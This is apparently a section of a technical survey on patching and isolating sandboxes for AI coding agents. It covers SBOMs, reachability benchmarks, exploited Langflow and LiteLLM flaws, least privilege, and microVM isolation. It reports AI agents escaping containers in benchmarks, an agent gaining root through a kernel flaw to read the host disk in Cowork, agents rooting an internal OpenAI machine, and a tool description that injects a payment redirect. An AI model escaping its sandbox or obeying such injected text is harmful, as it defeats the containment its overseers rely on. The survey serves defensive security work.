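Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw that lets code take control of that kernel can expose the host and every other container on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a flaw there gives an attacker control of the virtual machine but not necessarily of the host. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in the virtual-machine software or a resource that the host already shares with the virtual machine.

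Any code a coding agent runs can make system calls, so the agent doesn't need a vulnerable library to reach the kernel. A vulnerable library matters more when the agent, or whoever wrote its input, could not otherwise run code.

Marchand and colleagues' SandboxEscapeBench showed that leading models can escape from containers by finding and using known weaknesses, and one newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, has since saturated the benchmark. The tests covered misconfigurations, flaws in the kernel and container software, and mistakes in systems that manage groups of containers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the benchmark's designers introduced these weaknesses deliberately. The benchmark excludes unsafe deserialisation and other application flaws because these depend on which software an operator has installed.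 It also excludes escapes through virtual-machine software.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence of what a capable agent could do in a badly configured or outdated container. It does not measure how common such containers are, and its test environment had no active monitoring to detect or stop an attempt.

In July 2026, Accomplish AI showed that an agent in Claude Cowork's local virtual machine could read and write files across the user's Mac. The escape involved a known flaw in the virtual machine's kernel and a misconfiguration that shared the Mac's whole disk with the virtual machine, though only root could see most of it. No vulnerable library was involved. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a direct fix.

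Anthropic had said that the only parts of the computer visible to Cowork's virtual machine were the user's chosen workspace and one settings folder. That was apparently true for the agent's ordinary account, but not for root. The kernel flaw gave the agent root access, and with it the agent could reach the already shared disk without any failure in the software separating the virtual machine from the Mac.

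Later versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, which avoids this escape. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that people who still run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten its settings. In a statement reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Rieseberg explains that the desktop app now fetches files when the cloud machine needs them. An attacker with root on the cloud machine therefore no longer has direct access to the user's disk. However, the desktop app has to handle that machine's requests correctly, so flaws in the app and its libraries matter more.

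The OpenAI incident report also describes a separate episode on 19 July, in which agents used a published Linux kernel flaw to gain root access to a machine on OpenAI's internal network. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA then added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

The kernel flaws in both the OpenAI and Cowork cases were public before the agents used them, so up-to-date kernels could have stopped those steps. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that faster patching will not solve the problem, because similar flaws regularly appear in Linux and a given system will usually be exposed to at least one of them. He has no figures for how often this is true, and his company benefits if its finding is seen as important. But the argument is plausible for coding agents, which can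 try a newly published kernel flaw without first finding a way to run code.

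## Finding and patching vulnerable libraries

To remove a vulnerable library, an operator has to know it is installed, learn that its version has a flaw, decide how urgent the flaw is, and install a fixed version. The operator then has to rebuild the images that contain the old version and replace every sandbox still running from them. Any of these steps can fail without the operator noticing.

### Making an inventory

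The usual inventory is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and their versions. Tools typically create one by reading manifests and package records. An agent's SBOM should cover the harness, the sandbox image, the tool servers and the host machine, because each can have its own copy of the same library. An SBOM made when an image was built omits anything the agent installed later.

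Scanners can miss MCP servers as well as libraries that a vendor copied into its own folder. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined how 1,723 open-source applications declare the MCP servers they depend on. Of these, 85.2% list the servers in a file, but the file's name varies. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of the applications that use a file. A scanner can find a JavaScript project's declared libraries by opening `package.json`, but searching for `mcp.json` would find the server list in only about a quarter of all the applications studied.

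Almost a quarter of the applications (23.5%) use a database, sometimes alongside a file. One of them, ChatMCP, uses a file on computers and phones but browser storage on the web. A few applications hard-code the server or receive it as an argument at start-up. When the server is passed as an argument, no file or database records it, so an operator would have to look at what is running.

A scanner can't always check a server once it has been found. Majeed and colleagues say that no vulnerability database exists for MCP servers. General databases list flaws in some servers, including Anthropic's Git server, but other flaws appear only in a project's own issue reports. A fix to an official development kit also won't reach the 18.9% of the applications that use their own code to communicate with servers instead.

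The study covers public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, so companies' internal applications may differ. A language model did most of the classification and was right 96.5% of the time in a sample of 30 that the researchers checked.

When a flaw has no fix yet, users of 77.2% of the applications can switch off the affected server or tool. Only 37.2% require approval before a tool runs, so in the rest an enabled server receives whatever arguments the model generates.

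### Matching versions to advisories

A scanner compares each name and version in the inventory with a database of known flaws. The result can be wrong when a distribution backports a fix, which means adding it to an older version of the library instead of moving to a new one.

One example is libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines network access and runs on the host as part of virtual-machine software such as QEMU. CVE-2026-9539 is a flaw in libslirp that lets someone with root access inside the virtual machine read the host process's memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-9539* (2026) lists versions before 4.9.2 as affected.

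Ubuntu 24.04 and Debian 12 both have libslirp 4.7.0. Ubuntu's *USN-8550-1* (2026) lists package 4.7.0-1ubuntu3.1 as fixed, while Debian's *CVE-2026-9539* lists package 4.7.0-1 as vulnerable. A scanner that checks only for "4.7.0" will flag both packages, although Ubuntu's is patched. To classify both correctly, the scanner has to use each distribution's own records.

Scanners that search only CVE records can also miss real flaws, such as the vm2 flaw fixed in 3.11.7.

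### Judging whether a flaw is reachable

Many alerts are correct about the version but concern a flaw that nobody can trigger. The docling-core flaw could be triggered only when three conditions held at once. A supplier can issue a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable claim about whether a known flaw affects its product. If the product is unaffected, the supplier can include the reason in the statement, such as that the product never calls the faulty code.

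The claim that a vulnerable function is never called is less dependable for an agent's sandbox than for an ordinary program. An ordinary program makes the calls its developers wrote, which someone can check in advance. An agent that writes Python can call any function in any installed library, including one that no earlier task used. A supplier can reasonably say that its harness never calls the vulnerable function, but nobody can promise this for code the agent hasn't written yet. In the sandbox, it is safer to update or remove the library.

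*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can judge reachability in ordinary software projects. Its 75 cases came from 35 popular projects in Python, Java and Go. In each case, the agent received the project's code and the CVE of a flaw in one of its dependencies, and had to decide whether the flaw affected the project. The agent could search the web, but it received no advisory text or hints about where to look.

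People with experience in software engineering and security determined the correct answer for each case, spending about 30 minutes on each. The vulnerability affected the project in only 22 of the 75 cases (29.3%). In 38 cases, the project could not reach the faulty code. In the other 15, it was safe because of its configuration or environment, or because it did not contain the faulty code.

The researchers tested nine models, each with a ten-minute limit, and two ordinary scanners. Precision in the table is the share of "affected" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of affected cases that the method identified. The models' figures are averages over three runs.

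| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 72.7% | $1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 76.3% | 87.9% | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.4% | 77.8% | 68.2% | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 74.6% | 68.2% | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.2% | 79.1% | 53.0% | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8% | 68.4% | 75.8% | $0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.8% | 74.5% | 66.7% | $0.22 |
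| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.9% | 62.7% | 40.9% | $0.03 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71.1% | 75.1% | 54.6% | $0.04 |
| Trivy (scanner) | 38.7% | 26.0% | 59.1% | Not given |
| OSV-Scanner | 33.3% | 27.4% | 77.3% | Not given |

Every model was far more accurate than the scanners, which match versions and don't judge reachability in this mode. OSV-Scanner raised 62 alerts, of which only 17 were real, and missed five affected cases. But accuracy can be misleading here, because answering "not affected" every time would be right in 70.7% of cases, nearly as often as MiniMax-M2.7.

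Recall is more important for security because a missed flaw stays in place, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary update. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but missed more than a quarter of the affected cases. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about one in eight. An agent with these results could help prioritize alerts, but letting it close alerts by itself would leave some real flaws unpatched.

Some scanners can also check reachability by mapping which functions call which. Shi, Tsien and colleagues could test this only on the 30 Go cases, because the other languages lack reliable records of which functions are faulty. With this check on, OSV-Scanner's false alarms fell from 22 to 15, but it missed one of the seven affected cases, all of which it had caught without the check. The Go project's own tool, govulncheck, must build a project before analysing it, and it completed only 19 of the 30.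 A call map also can't show whether the program's settings ever allow a particular call.

The models were worse at explaining their answers than at choosing between "affected" and "not affected". GPT-5.5 chose the right category, including the reason when a project was safe, in 78.2% of cases. The researchers reviewed five errors in which it gave configuration as the reason when the official answer was unreachable code, and found both explanations valid in four.

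The test is small and has no JavaScript projects. All its cases come from proposed changes that mentioned a CVE and edited a dependency file, so 29.3% is not an estimate of the overall share of alerts that are real. The researchers also judged each project from its code and documented settings, which may differ from an actual deployment. Newer models may score higher, but they would have the same difficulty with facts that aren't in the code.

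### Deciding what to fix first

An operator with hundreds of alerts has to rank them. The CVSS score rates a flaw's general severity, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that anyone will exploit it in the next 30 days. For the libslirp flaw, OffSeq's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-9539* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium) and an EPSS score of 0.2%. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-9539* puts the flaw at the 12.8th EPSS percentile, which means most scored flaws are rated more likely to be exploited.

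Those scores are reasonable for the average machine, since an attacker first needs root access in a virtual machine. They are a poor guide for an operator who uses QEMU to confine agents. If the operator has given an agent root access so that it can install software, the agent already meets the main condition for an attack, and libslirp is part of the boundary meant to contain it. The operator should rank a flaw in that boundary above a higher-scoring flaw in a script that runs inside the sandbox and can reach nothing of value.

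A third source is CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA tells organisations to use it as one input when setting priorities. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. Most entries do not mention agents, but the catalogue now includes flaws in several popular agent tools.

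Langflow, a visual tool for building agents and workflows, is the clearest case. CISA warned in May 2025 that attackers were exploiting one of its flaws, and added three more in 2026:

| Langflow flaw | What it allows | Added to the catalogue | Deadline for US federal agencies | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | Anyone who can contact the server can run code on it | 25 March | 8 April | 1.9.0 |
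| CVE-2026-55255 | A logged-in user can run another user's workflow | 7 July | 10 July | 1.9.2 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Anyone who can contact a default installation can run code on it | 5 August | 7 August | 1.10.1 |

An operator who upgraded to 1.9.0 in March and stopped there would still have had the other two flaws. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected by the last one. The patching deadlines fell from two weeks in March to two or three days by the summer. Trent's *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026) reports another three-day deadline in November, for flaws in VMware, Cisco, Apache and SAP products.

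The second flaw in the table, CVE-2026-55255, shows why a flaw that lets attackers run code isn't always the most serious one. Langflow workflows often contain API keys and database passwords. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes the security company Sysdig's analysis of what this flaw adds to CVE-2026-33017, a code execution flaw. If one user runs Langflow alone, it adds nothing, because code execution already exposes everything. On a shared platform that keeps each customer's code in a separate sandbox, an attacker who can only run code is confined to one sandbox. CVE-2026-55255 gets past this separation because the platform itself runs the victim's workflow with the victim's credentials.

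LiteLLM, which passes an application's requests to different model providers, was added to the catalogue in June. The Hacker News (2026) reports that any logged-in user could run commands on the LiteLLM host through two functions for testing an MCP server before saving it, because these functions accepted the command that would start the server. The flaw affects versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7.

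In September, CISA added seven more flaws, including ones in LiteLLM, Starlette and the workflow tool Kestra, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Starlette is a Python library for building web services. Developers often have it without choosing it, because the popular framework FastAPI depends on it.

Attackers may be exploiting a flaw that isn't in the catalogue. Sysdig saw an attacker using the Langflow workflow flaw on 25 June, 12 days before CISA listed it.

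### How soon attackers act

Langflow's developers published the advisory for CVE-2026-33017 on 17 March 2026. According to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*, Sysdig saw attackers scanning for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later. The attackers were running exploit scripts within 21 hours, and after 24 hours they had begun collecting files that often contain passwords and other data. Nobody had published exploit code, but the advisory was detailed enough for attackers to write their own.

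Studying the fix for one flaw can also lead people to others. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that a researcher discovered the Langflow flaw while studying the fix for an earlier one from 2025. He found the same kind of mistake in another part of the program.

Twenty hours is close to a worst case. The flaw required no login and was in a server that people often expose to the internet, so attackers could scan for it. To exploit a PDF parser in a sandbox, an attacker has to get a file to the agent, and can't scan to find which agents have the old version. Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting attacks, used the case to argue that scheduled patching is no longer enough. The timings support that argument for exposed servers, where even a weekly update would usually have come too late.

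Attackers can also use agents to do this work. *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a Palo Alto Networks investigation into an attacker who tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with an agent running a DeepSeek model. When restrictive settings on one target blocked the agent's attempt to use CVE-2026-33017, the agent researched flaws in other products.

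### From the fix to the last old sandbox

A fix protects an agent only once the agent's environment is running it. Suppose researchers disclose a flaw in a C library that an agent's PDF parser uses. The operator gets this library through a base image built from a Linux distribution. The number of days for each step is assumed for illustration:

| Step | Days taken | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
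| The library's maintainers release a fix | 2 | 2 |
| The distribution releases a fixed package | 12 | 14 |
| The base image's publisher rebuilds it | 5 | 19 |
| The operator rebuilds, tests and deploys the agent's image | 7 | 26 |
| The last sandbox started from the old image ends | 30 | 56 |

The exposure window is 56 days, and waiting for old sandboxes to end takes 30 of them, more than the other four steps together. On day 26, the operator may record the flaw as fixed because every new sandbox is safe. If the operator started 1,000 sandboxes at an even rate over the 30 days before that, about 500 will still have the flaw on day 41.

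Testing and deploying the image in one day instead of seven would only shorten the window to 50 days. Replacing all the old sandboxes on the day of deployment would shorten it to 26.

The distribution's 12 days would then be the longest delay. The operator could avoid both this delay and the wait for the base image by building the library from its maintainers' source code. This would reduce the window to nine days, but the operator would have to track the library's later fixes without the distribution's help.

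Updating a library's files in a running sandbox may not remove the vulnerability, because a process usually loads the library into memory when it starts and keeps using that copy. Resuming a sandbox from a snapshot saved before the update can also restore the old library. libslirp runs on the host, so rebuilding the virtual machine's image doesn't update it. The operator has to update the host's package and then restart the virtual machine.

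Patching also doesn't undo an earlier break-in. Attackers who exploited Langflow took keys and passwords that would still work after an upgrade. Sysdig therefore advises operators who see suspicious activity to replace API keys, database passwords and cloud credentials as well.

### When "fully updated" does not mean patched

An operator can install every update that a distribution offers and still have a known flaw. The libslirp flaw became public on 24 June 2026, and distributions released fixes at very different times. The dates come from Ubuntu's notice, SUSE (2026), Mageia's *Updated libslirp packages fix a security vulnerability* (2026) and Debian's tracker:

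| Distribution | Fix released | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| SUSE Linux Micro 6.0 | 3 July | 9 |
| Ubuntu 22.04, 24.04 and 26.04 | 15 July | 21 |
| Mageia | 28 July | 34 |
| Debian 12 | None by early December | More than 160 |

If the distribution in the earlier example had taken 160 days instead of 12, the exposure window would have been 204 days. The distribution would then have accounted for most of the delay, no matter how quickly the operator replaced old sandboxes.

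Debian's tracker lists the flaw as a minor issue and marks the fix for Debian 12 as "postponed". Debian deliberately changes its stable releases slowly so that updates don't break working systems, and someone has to adapt and test each fix for the older code. Postponing this fix is sensible for people who run only software they trust in their virtual machines, but it is a bad choice for an operator whose virtual machines contain agents that might try to get out.

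Moving to Debian 13 solves this problem because Debian adapted the fix for that release's older libslirp 4.8.0. But the tracker lists six recent flaws in the library, and Debian 13 is still vulnerable to the other five. Debian 12 is also vulnerable to five of the six. One of the flaws present in both releases is a buffer overflow, which can sometimes allow code execution. Debian's testing and unstable versions have fixes for all six, but they change much more often.

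Some fixes never receive a security label. A developer may correct a crash without realising that an attacker could exploit it, or may not request a CVE. Distributions that backport only security fixes can then omit the fix, and a scanner has no record to match. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) reports that a fully updated system still lacked fixes that had not reached its distribution or had never been labelled as security fixes.

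Operators should check their distribution's tracker for the components that form a sandbox's boundary, rather than rely on the update tool's report that everything is current. They may also want newer releases of those components, even if they keep a slow-moving distribution for everything else.

### Updating at once or waiting

Installing new releases immediately shortens the time a system is exposed to known flaws, but it risks installing a malicious release before anyone has noticed it. Both dangers appeared in March 2026. The Langflow advisory came out on 17 March, and attackers were using the flaw the next day. On 19 March, attackers compromised Trivy, the scanner that Shi, Tsien and colleagues later tested. Help Net Security reports that the attackers published a malicious version, 0.69.4, and put malicious images on Docker Hub. They also redirected existing version tags in Trivy's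 GitHub components to malicious code, some of which stole credentials.

The Trivy attack probably led to a second one, in which malicious LiteLLM packages appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM's developers paused new releases while outside investigators reviewed their systems. The malicious packages could have reached many systems, since the security company Wiz had found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors.

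Waiting several days to install a new release gives researchers or other users time to discover whether it is malicious. The delay usually does little harm, because most releases don't fix an urgent flaw. When a release does fix one, though, attackers can learn from the published fix what to look for. A user who waited seven days to install the Langflow fix would have been exposed for about six days after the first attacks.

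A common compromise is to delay installing ordinary releases but exempt security fixes. With LiteLLM, the delay could have protected users from the malicious packages in March, and the exemption would have let them install 1.83.7 immediately to close the flaw that later entered CISA's catalogue.

The exemption should depend on an advisory that names the fixed version, preferably one that someone outside the project has reviewed, because an attacker who can publish a release can also describe it as an urgent security fix. A quick test in an environment without credentials would also limit the damage from a false advisory. Fixes that aren't labelled as security fixes would still wait with the ordinary releases.

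Waiting until a version reaches a certain age before installing it would not have protected people who used Trivy's existing tags, because the tags were already old when the attackers changed the code they pointed to. Pinning the identifier of one exact version, as YUL did for GitHub Actions, prevents this.

### What patching cannot fix

Maintainers can't patch a flaw they don't know about. In November 2026, CISA listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents had exploited it as a zero-day, before a fix existed, to gain root access. An operator with a complete inventory and same-day updates would still have been vulnerable. A fix can also be incomplete. N-able had to patch its N-central management software a second time because the first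 fix left another flaw, and attackers exploited both.

A scanner may report the last version of an archived project, such as Terrarium, as current for years, even though the project will never release another fix. Planning a move to another sandbox is easier when the project ends than after someone has published a new escape.

Unsafe settings also remain after an update, as they can with vm2. An operator running the latest version of Langflow can still expose it directly to the internet, which Sysdig advises against, or put a production database password in a workflow that only needs test data.

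## Limiting what a compromised process can do

Even a careful operator will sometimes run a library with an undiscovered flaw, but the operator can limit in advance what an attacker could do with the compromised process. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and it does so even when nobody knows where the error is.

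A script that extracts text from a PDF only needs to read one file and return text, so it can run without the user's other documents, a cloud key, an internet connection or the right to install software.

### Accounts, root and capabilities

An operator can run the harness and the tools under separate accounts. If only the harness's account can open the file with the operator's keys, the kernel will block a compromised parser running under a tool account from reading it. The parser can still read any file its own account can read, use the network and make system calls. Tools that share an account can usually read each other's files. Most of the extra work is setting permissions that let the harness pass files to the tools and collect the results.

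Separate accounts help only if the tools don't run as root. An ordinary account can still become root through programs such as sudo, which run as root no matter who starts them. The Linux setting `no_new_privs` prevents a process from gaining privileges by starting another program, and every program the process starts inherits the setting. It doesn't stop an attack on the kernel or on a root service that is already running. It also prevents an agent from installing system packages with sudo, so the operator has to include them in the image.

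In April, the sandbox company Daytona (2026) disclosed that code in a sandbox could steal a credential belonging to the account that had launched the sandbox. Customers' own sandbox images were safe from this attack if they didn't include sudo.

According to Docker's *Security model*, Docker Sandboxes instead gives a coding agent full control inside a microVM, including sudo, and the microVM is the main trust boundary. This suits agents that need to install software and run their own containers. But the agent can remove any restriction that depends on the microVM's own kernel, so the important restrictions have to be outside the microVM.

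Linux also divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, such as changing network settings or ignoring file permissions. An operator can drop the ones a process doesn't need, and a PDF parser needs none. A root process without capabilities can still use files that belong to root, and it can still reach kernel flaws through system calls. Some capabilities are broad, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that a process with it has much of root's power. Dropping capabilities causes few problems for a parser, but other programs may fail with obscure permission errors until someone works out which capability to restore.

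### System-call filters

A filter lists the system calls a process may make, and the kernel blocks any others or ends the process. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. A filter for a PDF parser could be much stricter, since the parser mostly reads a file, uses memory and writes a result.

The filter keeps an attacker away from kernel code that only the forbidden calls use, but the attacker can still reach flaws in the code that permitted calls use. A filter can check which call a process makes and simple numbers passed with it, but it can't read text such as a file name. So it can stop a process from opening files altogether, but it can't allow one file and refuse another.

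The main drawback is maintenance, because an updated library may start using a call that the filter forbids, and the parser will then crash. Coding agents need looser filters than parsers because they run compilers, debuggers and tests.

### Read-only and narrowly shared folders

If a container's own files are read-only, an attacker can't replace the parser or leave a program there to run later. The attacker can still read those files and write to any temporary folder the parser needs.

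Folders shared with the host need more care. Docker can give a coding agent's sandbox no shared folder, a private copy of the project with the original mounted read-only, or direct write access to the original. Direct access is convenient because the user's editor shows each change immediately, but it also lets the agent change files that programs on the host will later act on.

A flaw in Docker Sandboxes let an agent with direct access to a project change its Git settings, and Git on the host could later start a program named in those settings. The program ran outside the microVM with the user's permissions. stack.watch's vulnerability list, *Docker Sandboxes*, gives 0.50.0 as the fixed version. Giving the agent a private copy of the project avoids sharing writable settings with the host, but the user has to transfer the agent's changes back.

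A list of forbidden folders is weaker than a list of permitted ones. For example, the sandbox for GitLab's agents stops them from reading the folder that usually holds a user's login keys, but this kind of rule doesn't protect a password file saved elsewhere.

### Outbound network limits

Without a network connection, code in a compromised parser can't send data to an outside server or contact internal services. Removing network access is practical for a parser but not for most coding agents, which need to download libraries and read documentation. They usually get an allowlist of destinations instead, which someone has to maintain.

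Allowlists can also miss some kinds of traffic. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* records that Docker Sandboxes checked web connections against its allowlist but didn't check the domain names that a sandbox looked up. These lookups also leave the machine, so code could send data out by hiding it in the names. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a related gap in versions from 0.14.0 up to but not including 0.33.0. Docker Sandboxes blocked the messages used by network diagnostic tools when it created a network, but it did not restore the block after a restart.

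An allowlist can't make the permitted destinations safe either, as the uploads from Claude Cowork to another person's account showed.

### Short-lived, narrow credentials

Anthropic recommends a credential proxy, which keeps keys outside the sandbox. DZone reports that in a user's test of Docker Sandboxes, the sandbox had no API keys in its environment, but the agent could still make authenticated requests.

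A proxy hides the key from an attacker, but compromised code can still send requests through the proxy while the sandbox is running. The key therefore needs narrow permissions too, because the code could delete a database if the key allows it. Daytona's stolen credential could reach the organisation's other sandboxes and their files because it had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox. Its use would have looked like ordinary activity in the audit logs.

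Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University tested how quickly attackers use leaked keys by publishing 300 container images with decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic (Help Net Security, *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*, 2026). In the first round, with 100 images on Docker Hub, the median time to the first use of an AWS key was 51 seconds, and the shortest was less than eight seconds.

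A key that expires after an hour would not have prevented those first uses, but it would have prevented some of the later ones. Attackers tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication, mostly left them alone for weeks, and then emptied one account about a month after the last image appeared. Narrow permissions also helped. In the second round, nobody ran up model charges on the OpenAI and Anthropic keys with restricted permissions.

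The timings in this experiment show that an operator can't count on noticing a leak and revoking the key before anyone uses it. The keys were in public images, however, so the timings don't show how fast an attacker inside a private sandbox would act.

With narrow credentials, someone has to define the permissions for each task and issue new keys as old ones expire. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent fails partway through a job. People may then be tempted to give the agent a broad key and leave it in place.

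### Disposable environments

Deleting a sandbox after each task removes anything an attacker left inside it. It also keeps the next user from coming across an earlier user's files, which IBM's testers found could happen in one product. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* presents quick deletion as a way to recover when an agent goes wrong.

Deleting a sandbox doesn't recover data that has already left it or undo changes to a shared folder. A replacement created from the same image will have the same vulnerable parser, so the same file can compromise it too. The agent also loses useful state, such as downloaded libraries. An article published by Docker calls the arrangement wasteful because sandboxes can't share cached image layers, but considers the tradeoff worthwhile.

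### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

These controls need an environment to run in, and the main options differ in what they share with the host.

Programs in a container make system calls directly to the host's kernel. Google's gVisor adds a program between them that acts as a kernel but runs in user space, without the host kernel's privileges. This program handles most of the sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. A microVM has its own complete Linux kernel, as Docker's *Isolation layers* explains for Docker Sandboxes. Software on the host provides the microVM's virtual devices, such as its disk and network card.

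| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kernel handles the program's system calls | The host's | gVisor's user-space kernel | The microVM's own Linux kernel |
| What it shares with the host | The whole kernel, apart from calls that a filter blocks | The kernel, through a smaller set of calls | The virtual-machine software and the part of the kernel that supports it |
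| What could let code reach the host | A flaw in the host's kernel or the container software | Usually a flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel | A flaw in the virtual-machine software or its kernel support |
| Main costs | Very little overhead | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work | Memory for another kernel, start-up time and a host that supports virtualisation |

All three also share the physical processor and any folders and services the operator makes available. A microVM with write access to the whole host disk has little advantage over a container.

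Attackers have used the kernel flaw Copy Fail to become root on Linux systems, according to heise's *Error in Docker Model Runner allows sandbox escape on macOS*. Such a flaw is more dangerous in a container, which shares the host's kernel, than in a microVM, where it doesn't by itself expose the host. gVisor may block the attack if it handles the relevant system calls itself.

Firecracker's developers at Amazon report that each microVM starts in about 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MB of extra memory, excluding the time and memory needed by the programs inside it. Firecracker includes a tool that runs each microVM's host process under an ordinary account with restricted file access and a system-call filter, so an attacker who breaks out of the microVM is still in a confined process.

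A microVM is a sensible default for files from strangers or for agents that can exploit kernel flaws. gVisor is a good alternative on cloud machines that can't run virtual machines. A plain container may be enough for trusted code. The account, file and network controls above are worth using with all three.

### One parser flaw in two configurations

Suppose a company offers a service that summarises PDFs, and a stranger uploads a file that exploits a flaw in the parser. In one configuration, the parser runs as root in a long-lived container. The container has cloud keys in its environment variables, an open internet connection and a writable folder with every customer's uploads. In the other, the parser runs as an unprivileged process in a disposable microVM. The process can only read that file and return text, and it has no network connection or credentials.

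| What the flaw exposes | Root process with cloud keys | Unprivileged process in a microVM |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's own PDF | Yes | Yes |
| Other customers' uploads | All of them, to read, change or delete | None |
| Credentials | The cloud keys and any others stored in the container | None |
| Cloud storage and databases | Everything the keys permit | None |
| Network | The internet and any internal service the container can contact | None |
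| Later jobs | The attacker can alter the parser or leave a program running | Nothing survives deletion |
| The host | One suitable kernel flaw may be enough to reach it | The attacker needs a way through the virtual-machine boundary |
| The text returned to the harness | The attacker can falsify it | The attacker can falsify it |

The keys are probably the worst loss in the root configuration, because they can work from any computer, even after the operator patches the parser. Credential thieves already look for the other secrets at risk. Docker describes a malicious package that searched computers for settings files, login keys, cloud credentials, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets.

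An attacker who exploits the flaw inside the microVM mainly controls the returned text. This gains the attacker very little, because a PDF's author already has much of that control. The harness still has to treat the result as untrusted. It should accept only plain text up to a fixed length, because a more complex format could trigger a flaw in one of the harness's own libraries.

The restricted configuration takes more work to build, and it delays each PDF while a microVM starts, unless one was prepared in advance. The operator also needs to limit processor time and memory so that a hostile file can't keep the machine busy indefinitely.

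A coding agent can't work under such tight limits, but it can send PDFs to a separate parsing sandbox. A flaw in the parser then doesn't expose the agent's project or its network access. This only helps if the agent uses that sandbox, so the operator should remove the PDF library from the agent's own environment.

### Access policies for MCP servers

Working out what access each tool needs takes time, and many people install MCP servers they didn't write. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives each server a list of permissions and enforces it. The idea comes from Android, where an app declares that it needs the camera or the internet.

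A server's manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. The user then approves specific folders, addresses and environment variables. A program called AgentBox runs the server in a Docker container with only that access, so the server's code doesn't have to change. For example, a server that looks up places on a map may contact only the map company's address.

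The researchers used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation. Most servers needed to make outgoing connections (83.1%), read environment variables (79.6%) and read files (74.1%). About half needed to write files.

They then sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers. The paper's reported 80.9% accuracy rests on only 21 replies, of which 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it. Another four manifests were still under discussion, and 71 developers didn't respond. One developer pointed out that a server didn't need to read files because it only contacted online services.

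Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 decisions about whether a server needed a capability (96.4%), and matched completely for 28 servers. Most of those decisions were probably easy, since a typical server doesn't need a camera, a microphone or Bluetooth. Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifests left out, which may stop a server from working but doesn't give it excess access. The other six were capabilities that the generated manifests included but the researchers considered unnecessary.

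For the security tests, Bühler and colleagues first wrote a malicious server that tried to steal a login key. Without AgentBox, it succeeded. When AgentBox blocked the network, the server read the key but couldn't send it, and when AgentBox also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key.

They then tested 14 servers from two public collections of malicious and vulnerable servers. By their account, AgentBox stopped the attacks in eight servers, and in one more it stopped some attacks but not others. The remaining five got through:

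| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Two servers secretly changed the address they contacted | Blocked |
| Six servers tried to misuse files, commands or other system resources | Blocked |
| One server combined several kinds of attack | Partly blocked |
| One server's description told the model to redirect a payment made through another server | Not blocked |
| One server allowed SQL injection into a database it needed to use | Not blocked |
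| Three servers had attacks that didn't target system resources | Not blocked |

The SQL injection result is the most relevant to vulnerable libraries. The server needed access to its database, so an attacker who exploited the flaw could misuse that access without breaking any rule. Similarly, if an attacker exploited a vulnerable parser, AgentBox would protect resources outside the manifest but not those the server legitimately uses.

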